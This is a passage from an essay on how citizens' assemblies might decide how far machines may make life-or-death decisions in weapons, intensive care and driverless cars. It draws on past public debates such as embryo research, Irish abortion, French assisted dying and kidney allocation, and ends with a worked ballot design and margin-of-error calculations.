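In more recent British workshops, participants wanted both accuracy and human oversight. The Health Foundation, a charity, organised the workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026 for a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, which the medicines regulator, the MHRA, had set up. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, the 78 participants ranked accuracy first and generally expected a program to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They also wanted human oversight, particularly of higher-risk uses such as diagnosis, and saw AI as a support for clinicians rather than a replacement. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*, similarly report broad support, provided both safeguards are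 in place.

If a program diagnoses better than the doctor who checks it, her check can reduce accuracy, because she will sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis. In the medical scenarios, nearly all of the 2019 jurors gave up some explanation to get the most accurate system. It would be useful to know how many of the 2026 participants would give up some accuracy to have a doctor check the diagnosis.

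A representative group can also miss people who face different risks. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* describes separate online sessions with 26 people: 11 aged 16 to 25, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. Those with a learning disability set firm limits on AI's role in high-stakes decisions and expected much stronger evidence of safety. Carers doubted that AI could consider a patient's emotional situation. Six people cannot represent everyone with a learning disability, but they may have good reason to fear that a program tested mostly on other patients will fail them.

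Open consultations have a different weakness, because people choose whether to respond. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of the patients and members of the public who responded, 77 per cent thought the current rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 per cent of industry respondents thought them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. If every response had counted equally, the group that sent the most responses would have had the most influence.

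### Did deliberation change anyone's mind?

To measure whether deliberation changes people's minds, organisers need to ask the same people the same question before and after. It also helps to ask a similar group that doesn't deliberate, in case the news has changed everyone's views. The RSA says its process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns" about automated decisions. That is the organisers' impression, and a company that develops AI funded the project.

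The 2019 juries provide slightly better evidence. The organisers chose the 36 jurors partly to match the range of views in a national survey. Before the juries met, 23 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. In the stroke scenario, 31 jurors voted for the most accurate system, so at least 18 of those 23 must have voted for it. In the kidney scenario, at least 20 did.

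Their discomfort may have eased as they learned more, or they may not have been thinking of stroke diagnosis when they expressed it. They also had no option to vote for a human decision. In criminal justice, 28 of the 36 did not choose the most accurate system, so five days of evidence did not simply make them more favourable to AI. If their views changed, they became more accepting of unexplained decisions in medicine but not in criminal justice.

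We also can't assume that the rest of the public would reach the same conclusions. Each juror received £500 plus expenses, and most had answered an advertisement on a job website. The organisers matched them to the population by age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, but people who volunteer for five days of discussion may be more open than others to changing their minds. Other people in Manchester and Coventry also hadn't learned the evidence that the jurors heard.

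## What do earlier public debates about life and death teach?

The jurors in Manchester and Coventry could say what they wanted from a kidney-matching program, but they had no power over kidney allocation. Since the 1980s, other public debates, held through committees, assemblies and consultations, have led to new life-and-death rules on embryo research in Britain, abortion in Ireland, assisted dying in France, kidney transplants in the United States and self-driving cars in Germany. A 2003 British debate on genetically modified (GM) crops concerned food rather than life and death, but it is a useful comparison because far more people took part and it achieved much less.

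### Embryo research in Britain

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Scientists could now study human embryos in the laboratory, and no British law set a point at which they had to stop. In 1982 the government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules. Its members included legal experts, a social worker and a theologian as well as scientists and doctors, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. The committee took two years to make its recommendations.

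They disagreed most about research on embryos, which three members opposed altogether. The majority recommended allowing it until 14 days after fertilisation and making it a crime after that. At about 14 days the embryo forms three layers of cells with distinct functions, according to BioNews' *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*. A limit set in days is easy to understand, and an inspector can check it against a laboratory's records, though biology didn't dictate that exact day. BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?* compares the limit to a brick wall, because a lawyer whose client asks to go past day 14 can simply say no.

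Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but it ran out of time. By 1990 most MPs had come to agree with the committee, and they passed an act that set the 14-day limit and created a regulator to license research. The Baker Institute (2019), a research centre in Texas, contrasts Warnock's proposal with a 1979 American government report that also proposed a 14-day limit but never led to a law.

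People who think that an embryo has the same moral status as a child still reject the compromise, while some scientists now find it too strict. Until 2016, human embryos survived in the laboratory for five or six days at most, so nobody could break the rule in its first 26 years. Its long life is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Embryos reached day 13 in 2016, and BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* (2024) reports that the regulator itself proposed a new limit in 2024.

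### Abortion in Ireland

In 1983 Irish voters added an Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which gave an unborn child a right to life equal to its mother's and ruled out nearly all abortions. In 2016 parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly what to do about it. The Assembly's 99 members, drawn by lot, and its chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, met for five weekends over five months. Before voting, the members agreed which issues to put on the ballot and how to word them (Citizens' Assembly, 2017).

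98FM's *Citizen's Assembly Publishes Final Abortion Report* reports that 87 per cent voted against keeping the amendment in full, and 56 per cent wanted to replace or amend it rather than delete it. Sixty-four per cent favoured access to abortion on request in the law that should follow.

Politicians had to respond by a deadline. According to Hot Press, an Irish magazine, Laffoy had ten weeks to deliver her report, and a parliamentary committee then had three months from its first meeting to give its verdict. In a referendum in May 2018, 66.4 per cent voted to remove the amendment. By the end of that year parliament had legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

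The Pro Life Campaign called the Assembly a "farce" that had abandoned any pretence of balance (Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government*). Opponents also complained that nobody had invited groups of parents who believe they owe their child's life to the amendment, and they doubted that a referendum would pass (Irish Examiner's *Citizens Assembly makes historic call to legisltate for abortion*). The referendum did pass, but its result doesn't show whether the witnesses were balanced, because the vote could have gone the same way in either case.

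The Assembly may not have changed many minds about the amendment. Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time* cites a March 2017 poll in which only 16 per cent of the public wanted to keep the amendment unchanged, close to the 13 per cent of Assembly members who did. The Assembly probably affected politicians more, because they could now see that people who did not face re-election had studied the question and wanted substantial change.

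### Assisted dying in France

In December 2022, France's prime minister asked the Citizens' Convention on the End of Life whether the existing framework for end-of-life care suited the situations people face or needed changes. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) brought together 184 people drawn by lot for 27 days of debate over four months. According to the Convention's own summary, 75.6 per cent of those who voted favoured active assistance in dying. The full report, which also asked for better palliative care, won 92 per cent, so most of the minority apparently accepted it as a fair account of the disagreement.

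President Emmanuel Macron received the members in April 2023 and promised a bill by the end of that summer, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The bill did not reach parliament until spring 2024, and it lapsed when Macron dissolved the National Assembly in June. Olivier Falorni, a member of parliament, introduced a new one in March 2025. The Assembly passed it at each of four readings, but the majority at the last was less than half the majority at the first.

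| Vote in the National Assembly | For | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (first reading) | 305 | 199 | 106 |
| February 2026 (second reading) | 299 | 226 | 73 |
| 15 July 2026 (final reading) | 291 | 241 | 50 |

Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected the bill three times and a joint committee of the two chambers failed to reach a compromise, so the final decision went to the Assembly. The Constitutional Council upheld the law with three reservations on 14 August 2026, and it appeared in the official journal five days later. Doctors cannot use it until the government issues detailed decrees, which 24matins' *Aide à mourir* (2026) says are targeted for early 2027.

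The law covers adults with a serious, incurable illness that is terminal or advanced. Patients must take the lethal drug themselves unless they are physically unable to. Philippe Juvin, a conservative member of parliament, objected that the law will include people with several years to live (Tahiti Infos' *Fin de vie* (2026)). Catholic family associations took the shrinking majority as a sign of growing awareness of the dangers. Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron* (2026) reports that Sébastien Lecornu, prime minister at the time of the final vote, referred the law to the Council. The Convention helped to put the question before parliament but hardly settled the argument. Three-quarters of its members had supported assisted dying, compared with 55 per cent of the members of parliament who voted for or against the final bill.

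### GM crops in Britain

"GM Nation?" had a vaguer purpose. Britain was considering whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, and the official aim was to tell the government about "the nature and spectrum of the public's views" (quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004)). The government promised to take them into account. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form during six weeks in the summer of 2003. Campaigners counted between 400 and 500 local debates and more than 20,000 responses by the day before the consultation closed (GMWatch's *Public suspicion forces GM rethink* (2003)).

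Participants in the debate were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. The industry's trade body complained that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80 per cent of the forms, although its chairman had sat on the steering group and had not dissented from the report (GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*). Independent evaluators then surveyed a representative sample of the public and found 36 per cent opposed, 13 per cent in favour and 39 per cent undecided (GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*). The debate had picked up a real worry, since 85 per cent of people in the same survey said that we know too little about the long-term effects of GM food on health (Ipsos' *GM Food*). But it had largely missed the undecided, because people with no firm opinion seldom go to public meetings.

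The debate also closed before the government had published its scientific review and the results of its crop trials, so participants argued without the evidence that mattered most. MPs called the debate "an opportunity missed" and partly blamed a lack of money. In March 2004 ministers approved one GM maize with conditions and rejected two other crops that had harmed wildlife in the trials. Bayer, which made the maize, soon abandoned it. British farmers grew no GM crops, as most participants had wanted, but that outcome owed more to the trials and Bayer's finances than to the debate.

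### Kidneys in the United States

American transplant authorities took ten years, from 2004 to 2014, to decide who should be offered a donated kidney first. The old rules relied mainly on waiting time, so a kidney that might last 30 years could go to a patient who was likely to die within five. Patients, surgeons, data scientists, officials and advocates took part in the process, according to Stanford HAI's *Voices in the Code*, which describes a book about it by the scholar David Robinson.

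In 2007 the committee in charge of allocating kidneys discussed a score based on how many years of life a transplant would add, much like the rule that gives the intensive-care bed to the 34-year-old woman. Many people objected that it would push older patients down the list. A later plan would have matched most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but federal officials warned that this might be illegal age discrimination. Analysts simulated how each proposal would affect different groups, so people could debate predicted results instead of guesses.

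The compromise took effect in December 2014. The 20% of kidneys expected to last longest now went first to the 20% of adult patients expected to live longest after a transplant. For the other kidneys, waiting time still counted most. Waiting time was now measured from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) credits public input and transparency with making the overhaul possible.

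Age still matters under this system, because it affects how long a patient can expect to live. The participants were also mostly people with a connection to transplants, as they were in a 2022 exercise in which the transplant network, the OPTN (2022), asked 431 people to weigh possible priorities against each other. The old rules for allocating kidneys stayed in force during the decade the committee spent on its proposals. The delay was less deadly than it would have been for hearts, because dialysis can keep a person alive for years, as the ethicist Robert Veatch explained on The Kojo Nnamdi Show (2011).

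### Self-driving cars in Germany

In September 2016 Germany's transport minister asked a commission of 14 experts for ethical guidelines on automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. They held five plenary meetings, consulted outside experts and rode in test cars.

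The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under these rules, the state should license automated cars only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. If a crash is unavoidable, the software must damage property or harm animals rather than injure people, and under rule 9 it must not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.

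The commission found it harder to decide how much the number of people harmed should matter. It thought engineers could justifiably program cars in advance to injure as few people as possible, provided this lowered the risk equally for every road user. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. Yet it refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several others. The members could not agree on whether a car should hit one person instead of five if all six were already in danger and it had to hit either the one or the five. They recommended further study.

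In August 2017, two months after the report, the government adopted a plan to implement the rules (Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017)). A 2021 law then barred self-driving cars from weighing human lives by personal features. The main complaint about the commission is that it included no ordinary road users, and a much larger study soon suggested that such people might have chosen differently.

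### The Moral Machine

In 2016 researchers opened a website where anyone could judge what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each visitor saw 13 crashes and chose who would die in each. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. People most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than older ones, which means the young were spared about three times in four. People had weaker preferences for saving women, athletes and people of high status, so they spared executives more often than homeless people.

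Rule 9 forbids most of these distinctions. Awad and colleagues warned of a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult, but they did not claim that governments should follow majority opinion. They said their sample was self-selected and hoped governments would hold proper public consultations.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the website had produced some of these preferences by giving people no way to reject them. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom to save, and 87.7 per cent saved women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did. In a second study, 84.7 per cent wanted cars to ignore social status. But 53.1 per cent still preferred to spare pedestrians who were obeying the law.

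People answered that survey without discussing it, and adding one option reversed what the results seemed to show. In a discussion, a participant can ask for a missing option. The Irish members did something similar when they argued over their ballot papers. Visitors to the Moral Machine could only choose between two groups, so their millions of answers could not show that the question was wrong.

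Turning such answers into a program can also be unfair. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a proposal to estimate each visitor's preferences, average them and let cars follow the average. Suppose 70 people give a younger pedestrian 1 extra point, while 30 people, mostly old, subtract 2. The average is (70 − 60) ÷ 100, or +0.1. Since the car saves whoever scores higher, it saves the younger person in every otherwise equal crash, as if the 30 had never answered. In a discussion, the 30 could explain how the rule would affect them, though the 70 might still outvote them.

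*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues against using people's recorded preferences to test what is right. The same objection applies to a citizens' assembly, whose members can also be wrong, but they have to give reasons that other people can examine and reject.

### What seems to have helped

Here, a debate counts as a success if it leads to a rule that people then apply. Someone who thinks abortion is killing could call the Irish result a success only in this limited sense.

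| Debate | Who took part | How long it lasted | From conclusions to a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo research | 16 appointed members | 2 years | 6 years |
| Abortion | 99 people drawn by lot and a judge | 5 months | 20 months |
| Assisted dying | 184 people drawn by lot | 4 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| GM crops | Thousands of volunteers | 6 weeks | No rule came directly from it |
| Kidneys | Patients, doctors, officials and others | About 9 years | 18 months |
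| Self-driving cars | 14 appointed experts | 9 months | 4 years |

Warnock's committee and the German commission both worked before large industries depended on the answer, so strict limits disrupted little existing business. GM Nation? also took place early, before any British farm grew GM crops commercially, but good timing was not enough for it to succeed. Early timing was not essential either, since the Irish replaced a rule that was 35 years old. They could do so because a single vote could remove it. Similarly, the kidney network could rewrite its own formula. Both cases fit Collingridge's advice to keep technologies correctable.

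Participants must be able to answer the question they are given. The Irish members considered whether to keep, change or delete a particular clause. The kidney committee could compare formulas by their predicted results. GM Nation? asked for general views, and ministers could find support in them for almost any position.

Politicians found it harder to ignore the result of a public debate when they had promised to respond to it, especially by a set date. Irish politicians met their deadlines. Macron missed his by several months, but both opponents and supporters could see that he had. The British government promised only to take the public's views on GM crops into account, and nobody can show whether it did.

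A clear rule is useful after the debate is over, even though it doesn't settle the underlying moral question. An embryologist knows when an embryo reaches day 14, and a German engineer knows that her software may not use a pedestrian's age. People who disagree about the status of an embryo can still agree on whether a laboratory has broken the 14-day rule.

These lessons rest on limited evidence. The six debates differ in country, subject and method, so comparing them cannot show which feature affected the outcome. Debates that changed the law are also better known than those that politicians shelved. In France, for example, Macron dropped or weakened many proposals from an earlier citizens' convention, on climate, after promising to pass them on "without filter". Leaders may also make firm promises mainly when they already want the likely answer. Assisted dying was one of Macron's commitments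 for his second term, so he might have pursued it without a convention.

### Why AI is harder

Even the fastest of these debates took more than two years from the first meeting to a law. AI can change a great deal in that time. Between the French Convention's report and the law that followed, Russia began using a drone that can apparently select its own targets, and a drone guided by software killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. By the time an assembly's answer becomes law, it may apply to a machine that nobody uses any more. A rule about who must approve a death would stay relevant longer than a rule about a particular program.

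Private companies also control much of the information a public debate would need. The kidney network owned its formula, so it could publish every version and test it in public. A hospital that buys a ranking program may be unable to show residents how it works, and the supplier can change the program after residents have approved it. The German commission got expertise from carmakers by giving them seats, which made it somewhat less independent.

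Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for weapons. Warnock's committee could read published research and question the scientists who did it. An assembly on military targeting would want to know how often officers reject a proposed target and how many of the dead turn out to be civilians, but armies publish neither figure. Without such evidence, its members would be like the people who argued about GM crops before the trial results were out.

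## How could a public debate on delegation be organised?

A parliament that wants a better-informed debate than Britain had on GM crops has to obtain the evidence before the discussion starts and decide in advance what it will do with the result. For example, the parliament of a country of ten million people could set up a citizens' assembly to help it settle how much machines may decide in weapons, intensive care and driverless cars. The assembly's 150 residents, drawn by lot, would have nine months to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

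| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Parliament sets the question, promises an answer and orders the army, hospitals and car companies to supply their figures |
| 1–2 | Organisers draw the members, and a steering group chooses the witnesses |
| 3 | One weekend on how the programs work and how people use them |
| 4–6 | Two weekends on each field |
| 7 | Members settle the ballot and vote |
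| 8 | The public sees the result and responds |
| 9 | Members consider the response and vote again |
| 10–15 | Parliament answers and legislates |

The members meet for nine weekends, or 18 days, which isn't much for three fields. The French Convention spent 27 days on assisted dying alone. Parliament could hold a separate assembly for each field to allow more time for detail. But members of a single assembly have to explain why they would let a machine do something in a car that they would forbid in a weapon, and the comparison may help them work out what they object to.

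### A promise before the first meeting

A vague promise leaves politicians free to ignore the result. In autumn 2026 about 150 people drawn by lot from across the European Union gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, as The Brussels Times reports. The recommendations drew on more than 500 local events, and their subjects included political transparency, AI and media literacy. The Commission said that the proposals would inform its policies, but it could say that about almost any later policy. Handing over the recommendations creates no new rules, as iDNES.cz explains in *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky*. After an earlier panel on the EU budget, the Commission promised something more specific, to attach the panel's input to its legislative proposal.

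DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, recommends a stricter commitment in its *After the Assembly* guidelines. The authority should publish a list of the recommendations it will carry out and those it won't, with reasons, and report on progress after three months and every six months after that.

A deadline for the answer is useful only if missing it has a consequence. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a law banning the most dangerous uses of AI. The government had two months to reply (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The campaign group Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments. In the imagined parliament, therefore, the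 speaker must put the assembly's recommendations to a recorded vote if parliament has not answered within six months.

A defence ministry or an AI company could convene an assembly faster than a parliament could, but it would then be choosing the questions about its own conduct. In a speech summarised in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, published by DemocracyNext, the organisation's Claudia Chwalisz objects that AI companies set the agenda for the consultations they have run, leave out key questions and are not bound by the answers.

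### Dividing the question

The Joint Committee also wants to involve the public, but at a later stage. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it proposes that the law prohibit some uses outright and that the public be consulted on the details. Mondaq's examples include subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and very powerful AI that might escape human control. None is specifically about life-or-death decisions.

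For those decisions, it would make more sense to ask the public about the principle and leave most details to specialists. Residents can judge whether a machine may ever choose whom to kill, while lawyers and engineers are better at defining a class of target. The public still has to consider some details, because they can undo the principle. For example, a ban on attacks without human approval achieves little if a 20-second check counts as approval. The committee similarly thinks that merely having a human in the loop is not enough for automated decisions in general.

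Parliament must also choose which decisions to put on the agenda. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) think the moral case for a democratic decision is strongest when a choice affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. Drone strikes, allocating the last intensive-care bed and driverless cars on public roads all qualify. A program that reads a patient's scan doesn't qualify if she can ask for a doctor instead, so the assembly leaves that choice to her.

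Some tasks don't suit an assembly. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) would not ask one to diagnose a technical failure or direct the response to an emergency, because both need speed and diagnosis also needs specialists. An assembly can set limits on emergency powers beforehand and later judge whether officials kept to them. In the imagined country, members can say how accurate a weapon must be, but they don't certify that a particular weapon meets that standard or decide whether an officer is guilty of a crime.

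In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, Chwalisz recommends a neutral question in plain language. "How can our army use AI safely?" assumes that the army will use it, and "Should we ban killer robots?" is just as slanted the other way. A fairer question for each field would be "Which life-or-death decisions may a machine make here, if any, and on what conditions?" Members then answer it for each of the four degrees of delegation. Otherwise, someone who welcomes a program that warns doctors about a patient and someone who wants it to assign beds on its own would both count as "in favour of AI".

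Organisers can also influence the result by leaving a subject out. In spring 2026, during the war in Ukraine, another European panel made 20 recommendations on preparing for crises. The Brussels Times' *'An eye-opener'* reports that participants hardly discussed war. One of the panel's expert advisers suggested that the subject was perhaps "out of scope" so that it would not take all the attention. To prevent such omissions, the imagined parliament lets any 30 members propose an extra question, which the assembly adds if a majority agrees. Members also decide the final wording of their recommendations, as DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* advises.

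### Drawing the members

The organisers write to 30,000 randomly chosen households. If, say, 1,500 people agree to take part, a computer draws 150 of them to match the population by age, sex, region and education. This is meant to avoid the problem at GM Nation?, where people with strong views filled the meetings. For the autumn panel, recruiters instead went door to door in 150 randomly selected places, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026). That takes more work, but it may reach people who throw official letters away.

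A group can match the population by age and education and still differ from it in opinion. Suppose half the country would let a machine act alone in at least one of the three fields. If 6 per cent of those people accept the invitation and 4 per cent of everyone else does, the volunteers are split 60 to 40 before they hear any witnesses. Inviting more people doesn't change the split.

The organisers can correct for this by asking every volunteer a question from a recent national survey, then choosing a group whose answers match the national results. The Sortition Foundation's *It’s not rocket science* describes the same method for climate assemblies, which might otherwise attract only people who care deeply about the climate. The method corrects only for the attitudes that the organisers ask about. Paying members and covering childcare also help, because otherwise people with spare time and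 money are more likely to accept.

Parliament could appoint experts instead, as Germany did for self-driving cars. They would need less teaching and might write better rules. But knowing how a program works doesn't make someone a better judge of how many wrongful deaths would justify rejecting it.

### Evidence, witnesses and secrets

Supporters and opponents of delegation have equal numbers of seats on the steering group that picks the witnesses. Each side can check the other's briefing papers for factual errors, and members can call witnesses of their own. The main alternative, having a neutral secretariat choose all the witnesses, is quicker but gives the losing side an easy reason to reject the result.

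Equal time is fair when the disagreement is about values. Someone who thinks it is always wrong for a machine to kill should get as much time as someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters. Equal time is less fair on questions of fact, where one side may have much better evidence. If a large insurance study finds that driverless cars cause fewer injuries, giving a critic with no data as much time as the study would mislead members. It is better to ask both sides to agree on a summary of what is known and to list what they still dispute.

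Nobody can lobby the members before the draw, since nobody knows who they will be. Companies and campaign groups can still fund research by likely witnesses or press for sympathetic people on the steering group. Every witness therefore declares who pays her, and members report anyone who approaches them about the subject. Lobbyists get another chance after the assembly ends, when politicians have six months to weaken its recommendations. The recorded vote at least lets voters see which politicians weakened them.

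Secrecy is harder to deal with. An army may refuse to tell 150 members of the public how often its weapons hit civilians. Parliament could give them security clearance, but some would fail the vetting or refuse it, and those people might be the ones who trusted the state least. The rest of the public still couldn't check what the cleared members had heard.

The assembly can avoid much of the problem by setting conditions instead of judging particular weapons. Members can require that a drone kill at most half as many civilians by mistake as soldiers would, without knowing how accurate the drone is. A small team with security clearance, perhaps a judge, a statistician and a retired officer, can later check whether the drone meets the condition. If the army withholds its figures, the law treats the condition as unmet, which gives the army a reason to cooperate. The public still has to trust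 the team, however, and members may set a different standard than they would have if they had seen the figures.

### People whose lives are at stake

A random group of 150 residents can easily include nobody who has faced the decisions it is discussing. If 1 resident in 200 has needed intensive care in the past year, the chance that no member has is 0.995 to the power of 150, or about 47 per cent. Selecting from residents also excludes civilians in other countries whom the army's drones might attack.

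The assembly hears from people affected by these decisions. Witnesses in the weapons sessions include refugees who have lived under drone attack and soldiers who would have to fight without autonomous weapons if the assembly forbade them. Former patients, bereaved families and disabled people who fear that a program would rank them low speak about intensive care. Cyclists and blind pedestrians speak about driverless cars.

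Personal accounts can distort the discussion. A mother whose son was killed by a driverless car can tell her story, but people who died in crashes that such cars would have prevented can't. Organisers can partly make up for this by also inviting someone whose child was killed by a drunk driver.

Parliament could reserve seats in the assembly for the people most at risk instead of only hearing from them. That would give them votes, but the assembly would no longer resemble the country, and the organisers would have to decide how many seats each group deserved. The imagined parliament keeps the draw without reserved seats. It lets each group publish a statement alongside the final report and requires a separate answer to any group that says a recommendation would put it at greater risk.

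### Discussion, and what AI tools can add

Members talk in groups of ten, each with a trained facilitator who makes sure everyone speaks. The groups change at every session so that a persuasive member can't dominate the same nine people for months. Before each discussion, members write down their own view, which makes it easier to see later what changed their minds. Meeting costs far more than having members fill in questionnaires at home, but it means they have to answer people who disagree with them.

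AI tools might make these discussions cheaper or allow more people to join. The best-known evidence comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. Participants in small groups wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, then revised them after participants criticised the drafts. The project involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and opinions within many groups moved closer together.

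The advantage is modest, and the human mediators in the main comparison were other participants, not professionals. Participants also wrote to a program instead of talking to each other. People can agree on a well-written statement without understanding why their neighbours disagreed with it. Ovadya and colleagues think such tools could help with many kinds of democratic process, but Revel and Pénigaud would not let an AI summary bind anyone.

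A tool's risk depends on how much it decides, so members can apply the four degrees of delegation to the tools their own assembly uses. A translation program mostly informs. The European Commission uses one on its public website, but human interpreters worked at the autumn panel itself, according to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*. A program that drafts a group's statement recommends wording, which members may accept too readily, as doctors do with a program's diagnosis. A program that chooses which public comments members read comes close to acting alone, because nobody sees the comments it leaves out.

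Staff can check whether a program's summary of public comments leaves out any arguments. Suppose the program summarises 12,000 comments. Staff read 300 of them at random and compare the arguments with the summary. If an argument appears in 1 per cent of all comments, the chance that at least one of the 300 contains it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Staff should not exclude an argument just because few people made it, since those people may be the small group that a rule would harm.

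It also matters who made the tool. Alphabet owns both Google and Waymo, so a Google program would be a poor choice for summarising a debate about driverless cars. Even if the program were fair, opponents could not be sure of it. For the imagined assembly, AI translation and a checked summary of public comments seem worth having, while members and their facilitators can write the recommendations.

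### The ballot

Unlike most polls, the assembly's ballot separates people who think today's machines are too inaccurate from people who would object to a perfect one. This is the version for weapons:

**Compared with trained soldiers in the same conditions, how many fewer civilians would a weapon have to kill by mistake before the law allowed it to do each of the following? Mark one box in each row.**

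| The machine | Equal is enough | 25% fewer | 50% fewer | 90% fewer | At no accuracy | I can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| informs | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |
| recommends | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |
| acts unless a person stops it | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |
| acts alone | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ | ☐ |

**Must this advantage hold for every group of civilians that can be identified in advance, or only on average?**

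The most delegation a member allows is the last row in which she has marked an accuracy level. If she accepts recommendations from a machine that is as accurate as soldiers, but marks "at no accuracy" in the two rows below, she wants humans alone to decide, with advice from the machine.

The ballot for driverless cars uses deaths and serious injuries to compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers. For intensive care, members first choose a ranking rule, such as the best chance of survival, the largest gain from treatment or a lottery. They then say how much better than doctors a program must be at estimating the chances the rule uses. If they choose a lottery among everyone who needs the bed, the only thing to estimate is who needs it.

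Suppose members give these answers about letting a machine act alone:

| Field | Equal is enough | 25% fewer | 50% fewer | 90% fewer | At no accuracy | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 9 | 15 | 24 | 27 | 72 | 3 |
| Intensive care | 12 | 18 | 33 | 20 | 61 | 6 |
| Driverless cars | 48 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

If the best weapons available were only as accurate as soldiers, a yes-or-no vote on allowing them now would go 138 to 9 against, with three members undecided. Of the 138 opposed, 66 would change their answer for a more accurate weapon and 72 would not, so the vote would exaggerate support for a permanent ban.

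The assembly also needs a rule for turning these answers into a recommendation. DemocracyNext suggests requiring 75 to 80 per cent support, or at least 113 of the 150 members. Ninety members would let driverless cars act alone if they caused 25 per cent fewer deaths and serious injuries, and 120 would if they caused half as many. A simple majority would therefore set the required reduction at 25 per cent, and a three-quarters majority would set it at 50 per cent.

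With a high threshold, the law on weapons could depend on which proposal had to meet it. If 113 members had to agree before the law allowed a weapon to act alone, the law would forbid it, because at most 75 would ever agree. If 113 had to agree before the law banned such weapons at every level of accuracy, there would be no permanent ban, because only 72 want one.

Parliament should decide before the vote what happens if neither side reaches the threshold. It could reasonably choose a temporary ban where mistakes would be hard to reverse, and a limited trial where someone can stop the machine quickly. That would probably mean a ban with an expiry date for weapons and a trial in a few hospitals for intensive care.

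### What 150 votes can show

In the intensive-care vote, 83 of the 150 members, or 55 per cent, would let a program assign the bed by itself if it made 90 per cent fewer errors than doctors. The other 67 were opposed or undecided. A group of 150 is too small to show that most people support the idea, though a newspaper might report the result that way.

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives a particular answer, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 per cent of samples drawn this way would give a result within this margin of the true figure. For an even split among 150 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/150), or about 8 percentage points. A result of 55 per cent is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 47 to 63 per cent.

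| People in the sample | Margin of error for an even split |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points |
| 150 | 8 points |
| 385 | 5 points |
| 1,067 | 3 points |

The margin of error would be practically the same if the country had 100 million people. To tell a 55–45 split from an even one, the assembly would need about 385 members, which would cost more and leave each member less time to speak. A large majority is easier to interpret. If 113 of 150 members agree, the range is about 68 to 82 per cent, which is another reason to ask for three-quarters.

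The margin of error is eight points at best. The calculation assumes that everyone invited is equally likely to accept, which isn't true, and that members decide independently, though they have spent months talking to each other. One eloquent member could move 20 votes. The organisers could test for this by splitting the assembly into three groups of 50 that never meet. If all three reached similar results, one persuasive member is unlikely to be the cause.

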